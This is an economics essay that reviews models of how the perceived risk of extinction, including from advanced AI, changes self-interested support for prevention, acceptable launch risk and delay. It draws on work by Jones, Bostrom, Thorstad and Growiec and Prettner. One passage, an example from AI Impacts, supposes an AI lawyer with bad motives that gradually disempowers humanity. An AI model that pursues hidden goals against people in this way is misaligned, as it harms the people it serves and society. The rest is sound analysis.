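Extinction also has different implications for public spending than ordinary risks do. Pratt and Zeckhauser think a government should not copy the spending of a dying patient, who would pay almost anything because money is nearly useless to them. The government's money would come from taxpayers who expect to live and have other uses for it. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, likewise note that a high risk of death reduces what the patient gives up by spending, but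 not what society gives up. When the danger is extinction, however, the taxpayers face it too. A government that expected a 50% chance of extinction within the year would be right to value everyone's money at about half its usual worth.

### The competing-risks effect

Unlike the dead-anyway effect, which changes the value of money to a person in danger, competing risks change the value of safety, because someone who escapes one cause of death is still exposed to the others.

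Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argue in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* that a public health programme against one disease may also reduce deaths from other diseases, because people who are less likely to die of the first have more reason to protect themselves from the others. An earlier version, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (1997), reports evidence from the United Nations' childhood immunisation programme of such spillovers between medically unrelated causes of death. By the same argument, a new and deadly threat gives people less reason to guard against the old ones.

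The argument is too strong in its simplest form, the 1997 version, which holds that people will not waste resources on any cause of death except the most immediate. *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks* (Chang, 2002) points out that this is true only if people know when each cause would kill them. If one disease will certainly kill a person in 2040 and another would have killed them in 2050, delaying the second does not lengthen their life. If the dates are uncertain, either disease could kill them first, so reducing either risk adds something to their life expectancy.

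How much a background risk lowers willingness to pay again depends on bequests. *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001) finds that a background risk of death reduces the VSL, substantially if the risk is large and negligibly if it is small. If someone has a 30% chance of dying from something else this year, a safety measure is 30% less likely to do any good. If money is useless to the dead, the money saved by not buying the measure is also 30% less likely to do any good, and the two reductions cancel. If the person values what they leave behind, the money loses less of its value than the safety measure does, so they will pay less for safety.

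Since extinction leaves no one to inherit, a second extinction risk in the same year should not reduce what a selfish person would pay to lower the first. Danger in later years does reduce it, because a person who survives this year but faces a high risk every year after has gained only a short reprieve.

### A worked example

This loss is easiest to see in years of life. If a person faces a constant yearly hazard *m* of ordinary death and *M* of extinction, their life expectancy is 1/(*m* + *M*) years. The table compares two permanent reductions in *M*, with *m* set at 2%, which gives a life expectancy of 50 years when there is no risk of extinction.

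| Yearly hazard of extinction | Life expectancy | Gain from cutting the hazard by 0.01 percentage points | Gain from cutting the hazard by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47.6 years | 0.23 years | 0.23 years |
| 2% | 25 years | 0.06 years | 1.3 years |
| 5% | 14.3 years | 0.02 years | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 0.002 years | 0.45 years |

Believing the risk is higher considerably weakens the incentive to take an action that removes a fixed amount of risk. A reduction of 0.01 percentage points adds nearly three months of life when the hazard is 0.1%, but about a week when it is 5%. If an action instead removes a tenth of the risk, its value rises with the hazard up to about 2%, where extinction and ordinary death are equally likely, and falls after that.

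Willingness to pay depends on how much people value each extra year as well as how many years they gain. In Chang's model, people divide a fixed sum of wealth over the years they expect to live, so someone with 14.3 years left spends about 3.3 times as much per year as someone with 47.6, and each extra year is worth more money to them. With a standard utility function, willingness to pay for the 0.01-point cut falls by about 70% as the hazard goes from 0.1% to 5%, compared with a 91% fall in the number of years gained. Willingness to pay for the one-tenth cut keeps rising, even at a hazard of 20%. The higher value of each year is the dead-anyway effect again, spread over a lifetime. The effect is weaker for people who live on their wages, because they cannot spend next decade's salary now.

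Whether to assume a fixed amount or a fixed share depends on which risk the person now thinks is higher. Suppose somebody who supports pandemic defences becomes convinced that AI is likely to kill everyone within 20 years. The defences remove the same amount of risk as before, but the people they save now have less time to live, so the supporter's selfish reason to back them is weaker. Suppose instead that the supporter decides engineered pandemics are five times as likely as they had thought. If the defences would stop one pandemic in ten, they now prevent five times as many deaths, and the selfish reason to back them is stronger unless the hazard was already very high.

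Third, the person may raise their estimate because they have decided the problem is harder to solve. A given effort then removes a smaller share of the risk as the risk goes up. If, for example, the effort lowers the *odds* of catastrophe by a tenth, it reduces a 1% risk by 0.1 percentage points, a 50% risk by 2.6 points and a 99% risk by only 0.11 points. Effort therefore adds most to the chance of survival when the outcome is in doubt. Someone who is nearly certain to die may still give everything they have for the 0.11 points, as Pratt and Zeckhauser say of patients with a fatal disease, but only because they have no better use for the money.

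All the figures in the table assume that the danger returns every year. If it comes only once, and survivors can expect another 50 years, removing one percentage point of risk adds half a year to life expectancy whether the risk was 2% or 50%. Removing a tenth of the risk adds 0.05 years if the risk was 1% and 2.5 years if it was 50%. For a one-time danger, a higher risk estimate never reduces the years that prevention adds, and it increases them proportionally if the action removes a fixed share of the risk.

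Jones assumes that the risk occurs once and that spending removes a share of it. That is why, in his corrected baseline, safety spending does not pay for itself at a risk of 1% but is worth 8.3% of GDP at 5%. If the hazard returned every decade, the case for spending would grow more slowly as the risk rose.

A higher risk still doesn't make donating worthwhile for a self-interested individual. If the $1 trillion programme in the previous section halved a 50% risk instead of a 1% risk, and the dead-anyway effect doubled the value of each unit of risk reduction, a $10,000 gift would buy the giver about five cents' worth of safety, up from a twentieth of a cent's worth.

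### Impatience and "The Paradox of Doom"

Growiec and Prettner approach the question through the discount rate. In each period of their model, humanity goes extinct with probability *M*. If it survives, each person dies with probability *m*, and births add a fraction *b* to the population. They leave out every other reason for preferring the present, so the weight a person gives to the next period is the chance that somebody they care about will be alive then. The table gives this weight, the *discount factor*, for three kinds of decision-maker. The figures assume a 2% hazard of ordinary death, as in the example above, and births that exactly replace deaths.

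| Decision-maker | Discount factor | Yearly discount rate, M = 0.1% | Yearly discount rate, M = 5% | Weight on a benefit 30 years away, M = 0.1% | Weight on a benefit 30 years away, M = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | (1 − M)(1 − m) | 2.1% | 6.9% | 53% | 12% |
| Head of a dynasty | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 0.1% | 5% | 97% | 21% |
| Planner for all humanity | the same, in the long run | 0.1% | 5% | 97% | 21% |

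A selfish person does not care whether they die alone or with everyone else, so *m* and *M* affect them in the same way. For the head of a dynasty, births cancel ordinary deaths, so only extinction matters. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene", for which a birth only partly makes up for a death because a child carries half of each parent's genes. Caring about descendants makes people more patient at any level of risk, but they still become less patient when they learn that the danger is greater. When *M* rises from 0.1% to 5%, the weight on a benefit 30 years away falls by 78% in all three cases.

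Growiec and Prettner conclude from this that, paradoxically, a higher risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. People who come to believe the risk is higher become more impatient, so they invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction.

The last step does not follow from the model, because nobody in it can change *M*. The model covers how people who expect extinction would value a benefit that arrives later, such as a pension. The return on preventing extinction is instead a lower *M*, which makes every later benefit more likely to arrive.

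Adding that return to their equations gives a mixed result. If consumption stays constant, a selfish person's expected lifetime utility is proportional to 1/(m + M − mM), which is almost the same as the life expectancy in the worked example. Permanently cutting the hazard by a tenth is therefore worth about six times as much to them when the hazard is 2% as when it is 0.1%, even though they are more impatient at 2%. Over that range, the paradox does not hold for a selfish person.

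The paradox applies more strongly to a dynasty, whose expected utility is inversely proportional to the yearly hazard, M. Permanently cutting the hazard by a tenth lengthens the dynasty's expected future by 111 years when the hazard is 0.1% a year, but by only 2.2 years when it is 5%. The gain is so much larger in the safer world because ordinary death no longer limits how long the benefit lasts. For permanent cuts in a constant hazard, the paradox holds for people who care about their descendants, but for people who care only about themselves it fails at hazards up to about 2% a year.

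Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believed that an intervention would lower the risk, they could approve it and reduce their estimate of *M* at the same time. But this exception covers almost every case that matters, since few people would pay for a preventive measure they expected to have no effect. *The Economics of p(doom)*, which the two published earlier the same year, lets a planner pay to remove the risk, and the planner gives up most of its consumption to do so.

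The paradox also explains poorly why governments spend so little on prevention today. Growiec and Prettner say that policymakers behave as if *M* were about zero, and people who don't acknowledge a risk cannot have become impatient because of it. Even if they did acknowledge it, their impatience might increase too little to notice. Growiec and Prettner cite an average discount rate of about 33% a year in experiments and about 5% in models of whole economies. An extinction hazard of 0.1% a year would add little to either.

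The argument is more convincing for preventive measures that take a long time to work. Suppose a programme to train specialists or build a new agency would reduce the risk only after 20 years. A selfish person with the hazards in the table has a 65% chance of living to see the benefit begin if *M* is 0.1%, and a 24% chance if it is 5%. Believing in a high and continuing danger should therefore move people's support away from slow measures and towards quick ones, even where it increases the total they would be willing to spend. (There is separate evidence, which a later section covers, that people who fear a catastrophe save less.)

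In the model, uncertainty about when humanity will end makes people more impatient. Growiec and Prettner show that if everyone knew the year, people would discount the years before it only for the chance of their own earlier death. They would have no reason to plan beyond that year, but they would be no more impatient about the time they had left.

### The value of prevention for humanity

Thorstad reaches a related conclusion about people who care equally about every generation. He argues that a very high risk often undermines the view that prevention is overwhelmingly important. Many people who hold that view also think the risk is very high, and they usually take the high risk as support for it.

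He starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth if *r* is 20% and nearly 1,000 if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that people alive today can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, with no effect on later centuries. Getting through the century is worth *v* for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for what may follow, which adds up to v/r. The action raises the chance of getting through by *fr*. Its value is therefore

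fr × v/r = fv

In this model, the value of cutting the risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether that means going from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to avert a catastrophe now, but the future it would save is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the action removes a fixed amount of risk instead, it is worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of the same size in percentage points is worth 100 times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

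More generous assumptions raise the value of prevention most for people who think the risk is low. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's argument, considers a future in which the value of successive centuries grows with the square of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the present century if the risk is 20% a century, and about five million times if it is 0.02%. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of the present century when the risk is 20%.

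The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the danger is temporary. An action that helps humanity survive it then secures a very long future. Thorstad accepts that this would restore the case for prevention if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries. *High risk, low reward* compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

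The commenter's intuition can also be correct if the danger is temporary. Apart from a small term for the dangerous centuries themselves, the value of the action in Thorstad's model is then proportional to r(1 − r)^(N − 1), where *N* is the number of dangerous centuries. With one dangerous century, the value rises in proportion to the risk, *r*. With five, it rises until *r* reaches 20% and then falls, and with ten it starts to fall at 10%.

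Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon. People who think the present risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. The astronomer Carl Sagan and, following him, Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. Greater international unity, for example, would lead countries to count foreigners' deaths as well as those of their own citizens. This would make prevention at most 20 times as important to a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as important to China or India, which each have more than 15%.

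Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas the dangers that worry people most come from technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. And Aschenbrenner's result describes what societies would do if they spent the right amount on safety, but free riding gives them reason to spend too little. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting one body in control of all the risks.

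These objections have much less force against the argument from self-interest. For someone who values the whole human future, a remaining risk of 1% a century lowers the value of the one-tenth cut from 16 centuries to 1.6 in the case with two dangerous centuries. For a selfish person with a 2% yearly chance of ordinary death, the same remaining risk shortens life expectancy by about three months, from 50 years to 49.75. A selfish person needs only a few fairly safe decades after the present danger, not permanent safety for humanity. If they expect those decades, they can treat the danger as a single event, and a higher estimate of the risk gives them more reason to support measures that would remove a given share of it.

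## When self-interest favours accepting the risk

Some dangers, unlike an asteroid, come with something people want. Advanced AI could kill everyone, but it could also make people much richer or cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them. A selfish person who thinks the danger is high may still want the technology, because without it they will die anyway.

### The acceptance rule

Suppose a person expects to live L₀ more years without the technology, and L₁ more years if it arrives and goes well. With probability *p* it goes badly and they die at once. Going ahead raises their life expectancy if

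(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀

or, rearranged, if *p* is below 1 − L₀/L₁. If success would give everyone 60 more years, someone who otherwise expects 15 should accept a risk of up to 75%, while someone who otherwise expects 50 should accept no more than about 17%. The two may agree completely about the danger and want equally to stay alive. If life after success were also twice as good, L₁ would count double and the limits would rise to 88% and 58%.

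A person can therefore believe the risk is high and still not want to prevent it. For the person with 15 years left, a 50% chance of extinction is worth accepting if the only alternative is never having the technology.

### Richer lives and longer lives

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. (A journal published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024); the figures here are from the working paper.) In his simplest model, AI raises the growth of consumption to 10% a year, against the 2% that Americans are used to, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society chooses how long to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

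δ × v(c) < g

where *δ* is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate and *v(c)* is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts *v(c)* at about 6 for the average American today. The expected loss from the first year is therefore 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain.

As people get richer, life becomes more valuable to them, and eventually they should stop running the AI. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, *γ*. With *γ* at 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With *γ* at 2, it stops after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly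 risk is 2%, society never starts the AI, because the expected loss is 12% of consumption. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

In his second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality either stays the same or halves. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

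| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The drop between the top row and the others comes from a ceiling on satisfaction. With *γ* at 2, if a year of average American life is now worth 6 units, no amount of money can make it worth more than 7. Infinite wealth would improve each year by a sixth, and ordinary growth would deliver part of that anyway. This cannot justify a large risk of losing every remaining year. Log utility has no ceiling, so enough money can justify almost any risk short of certain death. In the 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner likewise find that their planner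 is cautious unless satisfaction has no ceiling.

Better health avoids the ceiling because it adds years of life instead of improving them. Jones describes this gain as being "in the same units" as the extinction risk. In his equations with *γ* at 2, halving mortality while growth stays at 2% would justify a risk of 26% by itself, so nearly all of the 29% in the table comes from the health gain.

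Jones describes a planner who chooses for a whole population, but the same equations fit a selfish individual who discounts the future at 1% a year. Mortality of 1% a year gives that individual 100 more years to live, which is more than most adults have left. With 40 years left and *γ* at 2, the limit on acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 5.6% if AI only makes people richer, and from 29% to 40% if it also halves their mortality. With 15 years left, the limit for wealth alone is still about 5.5%, so old age is a reason to accept more risk only if AI will extend life.

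Jones points out that people with low incomes gain more from extra consumption, so they should accept greater risks. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own yearly consumption, and would accept the 2% yearly risk that the average American refuses.

None of these calculations includes the option of waiting until the technology is safer, although Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best. Houlden extended the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) to include pauses, writing for readers outside economics. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pauses are worthwhile.

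### Waiting for a safer launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he examines how long to wait before building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

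He assumes that the average living person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The acceptance rule then allows a risk of up to 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is based on weighting a year of life in the distant future the same as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, which makes the 1,400 years worth about 33 undiscounted years and the 40 years about 18, so the limit falls to 44%. At the 1% rate that Jones uses, it is 69%. These are still very large risks, but a person who discounts the future at 3% would refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of 1,400 years of life.

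To model waiting, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage every year. The table gives the delay that maximises the life expectancy of people now alive, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14 years | 31 years |
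| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. That looks like a misprint, since his formula gives 31.)

If safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. The longest delays come in between, when the initial risk is high. Roughly speaking, another year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance of dying during that year. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

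(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by 10% a year, people acting in their own interest would launch at a risk of 19%, or immediately if the risk was already lower.

That result depends heavily on *m₀*. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but most people's chance of dying is low now and rises with age. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population, so about a third as many people would die during a year's delay as the model assumes. With *m₀* at 0.8%, the best time to launch is when the technology's risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. If that risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to about 11 years, or slightly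 less because today's population is ageing. If the initial risk is only 5%, launching immediately is still best.

Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system is finished, because researchers can then study it directly. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year and then 5% a year for five years. With some discounting and better lives after launch, the best pause is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before using it fully. The case for hurrying at the start depends on the burst of safety progress once the system exists and on the 2.5% mortality rate, which is too high for the near future.

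### Who can afford to wait

A person choosing between launching now and never launching should consider how many years they have left, but if they could launch later instead, they should consider how likely they are to die while they wait. If the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should favour launching at a risk of 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has about the same yearly risk of death as Bostrom expects everyone to have after a successful launch. Launching earlier would not make them safer this year, so they should wait as long as the risk of catastrophe keeps falling.

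Almost all young people, then, would live to receive benefits that arrive ten years late. At the mortality rates Bostrom cites for people aged 20 to 25, fewer than one in 100 would die during the wait. An 80-year-old with heart disease may not live that long. Bostrom accepts that old, sick, poor or unhappy people have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier. Cheap and effective anti-ageing treatments would make it later, because older people could wait as well.

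Caring about children makes older people more cautious. Suppose the person with 15 years left cares as much about a grandchild with 50 years left as about themselves, and that success would give each of them 60 years. The highest risk they would accept falls from 75% to 46%. Bostrom replies that young people love their parents and grandparents too, so the two effects may roughly cancel across the population. But this gives an elderly person making the decision no reason to ignore their grandchildren. It also doesn't apply to children who are not yet born, who have the most to lose from extinction and whose interests Bostrom leaves for later work.

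### A gamble that affects everyone

A surgical patient risks only their own life, but a society that launches a technology that might kill everyone also imposes the risk on people who would have refused it. Suppose the risk of death is 30% and success leaves everyone with 60 years to live. Someone with 15 years left gains 27 years of life expectancy, while someone with 50 left loses eight. Their average rises by nearly ten years, which hides the second person's loss. If success instead gives everyone 1,400 years, even someone with 60 years left would accept a risk of up to about 96%, so people no longer disagree about whether to launch, but those of different ages still disagree about when.

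The mathematician Olle Häggström's main demand in *Full speed ahead!* is that nobody take such a step without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's people. He criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and for counting people's well-being while mostly ignoring their preferences. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of death from AI for a chance to live to 1,000.

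The objection about preferences matters most for an argument from self-interest, because a person who has no wish to live for 1,000 years has little to gain from the gamble. Bostrom does allow each extra year to be worth somewhat less than the one before, but this lengthens the best delays only modestly. Even someone more cautious than he assumes, who would accept at most a 10% chance of death to double their remaining years, would accept up to 42% to go from 40 years to 1,400, given the type of utility function he uses. For the acceptable risk to fall to Häggström's 1%, people would have to see almost no value in life beyond its normal length, or care a lot about things other than their own survival. Häggström may well be right that they do, but he offers no survey to show it.

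Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised related objections. One argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago if they had. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse a view that counts only existing people, but studies it as one part of a more plausible view. Another commenter expected people to quote the paper in favour of speeding up AI, despite its statement that it supports no particular policy. Within days of publication, Clark (2026) summarised it in the newsletter *Import AI 445* under the words "so we should go for it".

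### Private gain and rivalry

Bostrom asks what would be best for living people taken together. But individuals decide whether to build or use a dangerous technology, and most of the harm they risk would fall on others. In an example from AI Impacts, a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client may choose the AI even though they believe that it has bad motives and that using such systems gradually disempowers humanity, which they care about.

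Private and public interest are far apart in this case. If the client's life is valued at the VSL of $10 million, they are better off taking the $9,900 saving unless it raises their own chance of death by more than about one in 1,000. If the harm to all 340 million Americans counted in full, the saving would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk by less than three in a trillion. AI Impacts adds that the catastrophe may be decades away, so the client could enjoy the money for most of their life even if it happened.

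Rivalry further reduces the private cost of taking the risk. If there is a 90% chance that somebody else will run the same risk anyway, a developer who goes ahead with a 20% chance of extinction adds only two percentage points to the probability of extinction. On a $10 million stake, that is an expected loss of $200,000 instead of $2 million. A developer who stood to earn $1 million would refuse if nobody else could build the system, but accept if a rival probably would.

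The pressure is greater when each developer believes their own system is the safest. Goedecke reports in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many AI researchers expect the first superintelligence to be able to stop all competing projects, which makes it more important to be first. A developer might have 50 years left to live, or 60 if the technology succeeds, and put the risk of extinction at 20% for their own system and 40% for a rival's. They can then expect 50 more years if nobody builds it, 48 if they build it first, and 36 if the rival does. They would rather nobody built it, but if they can't stop the rival, it is in their interest to hurry. A rival who believes their own system is the safer one will hurry for the same reason.

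### Mitigation, delay or haste

People who want the technology soon still have a selfish reason to want it to be safe. For a given launch date, everyone gains from a lower risk, and those who expect most from success gain most. If success would give a person 60 more years of life, removing one percentage point of risk adds about seven months to their life expectancy. If it would give them 1,400 years, the same reduction adds 14 years. Bostrom's assumptions therefore strengthen the selfish case for safety research that causes no delay, though they also raise the risk a person would accept and do not solve the problem of free riding.

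Safety research can also bring a launch forward. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) concludes that selfish actors should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole, and that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. Suppose the person with a limit of 75% controls a system with an 80% chance of killing everyone. They will not launch it, but if new research cuts the risk to 70%, they will, exposing everyone else to a danger they would otherwise have avoided.

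Self-interest favours delay when each year of waiting reduces the risk by more than the person's own chance of dying that year. A small reduction is enough for a healthy young adult, while the average living person needs a 20% risk to fall by a little over half a percentage point a year. Self-interest favours haste for people who are close to death and expect to be cured, and for anyone who thinks the risk is already low or that further research will hardly reduce it. Haste also makes sense for a developer who would prefer to wait but expects a less careful rival to go ahead. An enforceable agreement that slowed both developers would remove this last reason, and each could support it out of concern for their own life.

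## Models of institutions that outlive their members

A selfish adult has no reason to pay for protection against a disaster that is 200 years away. But economists have described ways an organisation or a market could get such a person to provide that protection, and in each of them someone younger rewards the person for it. The younger person may be a new member who keeps up the organisation's customs, a buyer who takes over a firm, or, as in the eternal company, an investor who expects to sell to another investor later.

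### Members who depend on their successors

Cremer argued in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) that people with finite careers cooperate more if their organisation has no end date. In *Working and Shirking*, Dickson and Shepsle restate his result as a game. In every period, a group produces something that benefits all its members equally, such as the defence of a village. Each contribution gives every member one unit of benefit, but the contributor gives up more than one unit to make it, so nobody has a selfish reason to contribute if the game lasts only one period.

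Suppose that one person joins an institution each period and everyone stays for three periods. A contribution takes 2 units from the member who makes it and gives 1 unit to every member, including the contributor. By custom, the young and middle-aged members contribute and the old member does not. If anyone breaks the custom, everybody stops contributing for good. A middle-aged member who contributes breaks even now and receives 2 units in old age without contributing. One who refuses receives 1 unit now, from the young member's contribution, and nothing later. The young member faces the same choice between 2 units and 1, but must wait two periods for the 2 units. The old member has no future benefits to lose, so the threat of ending contributions cannot make them contribute. Cremer likewise found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the most arduous tasks.

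The arrangement fails if members know when the group will end. If it will dissolve after its tenth period, nobody contributes in the tenth. Middle-aged members in the ninth then have no comfortable old age to protect, so they stop too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A constant chance of dissolution does less harm. In the example, the young member still gains by contributing as long as the group has at least an even chance of surviving two more periods. If a period lasts 15 years, this condition holds when the chance of dissolution is at most 2.3% a year.

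Village defence benefits people who are alive to enjoy it. To see whether the same custom could support work on a distant danger, suppose each young member must also do something that will help nobody for 100 years, and that refusing counts as breaking the custom. If the group is certain to continue, a young member will accept a burden of up to 1, which is everything they gain by staying in the group. The limit falls to 0.94 with a 0.1% yearly hazard of extinction, 0.48 at 1%, and 0.09 at 2%. A higher risk of extinction reduces the amount of long-run work the group can demand from selfish members, because they are less likely to receive their reward.

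Other models allow a great deal of cooperation. In *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992), a group can come close to sustaining any mutually beneficial outcome if its members live long enough and overlap for long enough. But "mutually beneficial" here means beneficial to the members. The threat that enforces the 100-year duty could equally well enforce a custom without that duty, and every selfish member would prefer such a custom. Someone has to build the long-run purpose into the custom at the start, and the model does not explain that person's motive.

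The threat may not be believable. Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000), in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations*, argue that if people's beliefs are rational, any later generation in the same situation as the founders must do as well as the founders did. After a breach, the next young member is in that situation and could restart the custom without the costly duty. Members may also vote to lighten the work. Dickson and Shepsle find that the youngest and oldest both want as many contributions as the group can sustain, while people in mid-career may want fewer. If a contribution in the example costs slightly more than 2, the middle-aged member would prefer a custom under which only the young contribute.

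Laboratory tests have not been encouraging. In *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*, Xu and Potters (2018) found at best weak support for the idea that overlapping membership promotes cooperation. In *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), the players failed to take advantage of the game's structure over time.

### A reputation that can be sold

A retiring member with something to sell does not have to rely on a custom. *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) models the sale of a firm's name. An owner buys the name, trades under it for a while and then sells it. The name sells for the same price again if the owner has treated customers honestly, and is worthless otherwise.

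Suppose customers will pay a trusted workshop $10,000 a year more than an unknown one. At an interest rate of 5%, the workshop's good name is worth $200,000. An owner about to retire could make $50,000 by cheating everyone in the last year, but would then lose $200,000 when selling the workshop. So the owner stays honest to the end, even without caring what happens to the workshop afterwards.

A firm's name keeps its price only because each buyer expects to find another. If everyone knew who the last owner would be, customers would expect that owner to cheat because they would have nobody to sell to. Customers would then refuse to pay extra, and the name would lose its value at once. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* describes an exception in which people buy and sell names even in an economy with a fixed end, because customers cannot see when a name changes hands. Marvel and Ye (2008),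 in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, find that successful firms capture the full value of their reputation when they sell, but earn a smaller premium for good performance while they are operating. If people discount the future, everyone in the model ends up worse off than if nobody could sell a name.

The owner of a saleable name profits from behaviour that customers can observe and care about. Customers can tell whether the workshop's chairs fall apart, but not whether a laboratory has lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million. If they don't reward that reduction, the laboratory's owner gains only a slightly higher chance that the name survives, which is worth $1,000 for a name worth $1 billion. Reputation could reduce existential risk more if inspectors could certify a laboratory's precautions and customers refused to deal with laboratories that failed,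 but the customers would need their own motive for refusing.

### Owners who gain from safety after their death

The price of land or a factory depends on what it will earn for later owners, so a policy that helps those owners can also enrich the present one. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Exploring selfish incentives for pursuing climate policy* (2025), the economist Alessandro Peri gives the example of a house by a lake. If somebody cleans the lake, the value of the house rises, so the owner gains even if they don't like the lake.

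A homeowner can gain from benefits they will never see. Suppose cleaning up a lake costs the owner $10,000 and, after 30 years, makes living in the house worth an extra $1,000 a year forever. At a 3% interest rate, this raises the house's present price by about $13,700, so an 80-year-old who plans to sell has a selfish reason to pay for the clean-up. If buyers believe there is also a 1% chance of extinction each year, the price rises by only $7,700, which is less than the clean-up costs, so the owner doesn't pay for it.

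*The Political Economy of Environmental Policy with Overlapping Generations* (Karp and Rezai, 2012) turns this into a model of a whole economy. People live for two periods and care only about themselves. The young work, and the old own all the capital, which they sell to the young before they die. A tax protects a natural resource from overuse. It lowers everyone's current income, but a healthier resource makes goods cheaper in later periods, so capital's earnings will buy more. The price of capital reflects all its later earnings, so it rises immediately. The old gain more from the higher price than they lose in income.

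The young lose, because the tax lowers the buying power of their wages and the later improvement does not usually make up for it within their lives. They would oppose the tax unless the old compensated them, for instance with a larger share of the revenue. Karp and Rezai conclude that the main conflict over such a policy is between people alive at the same time, and that a bargain between them can benefit every later generation without altruism.

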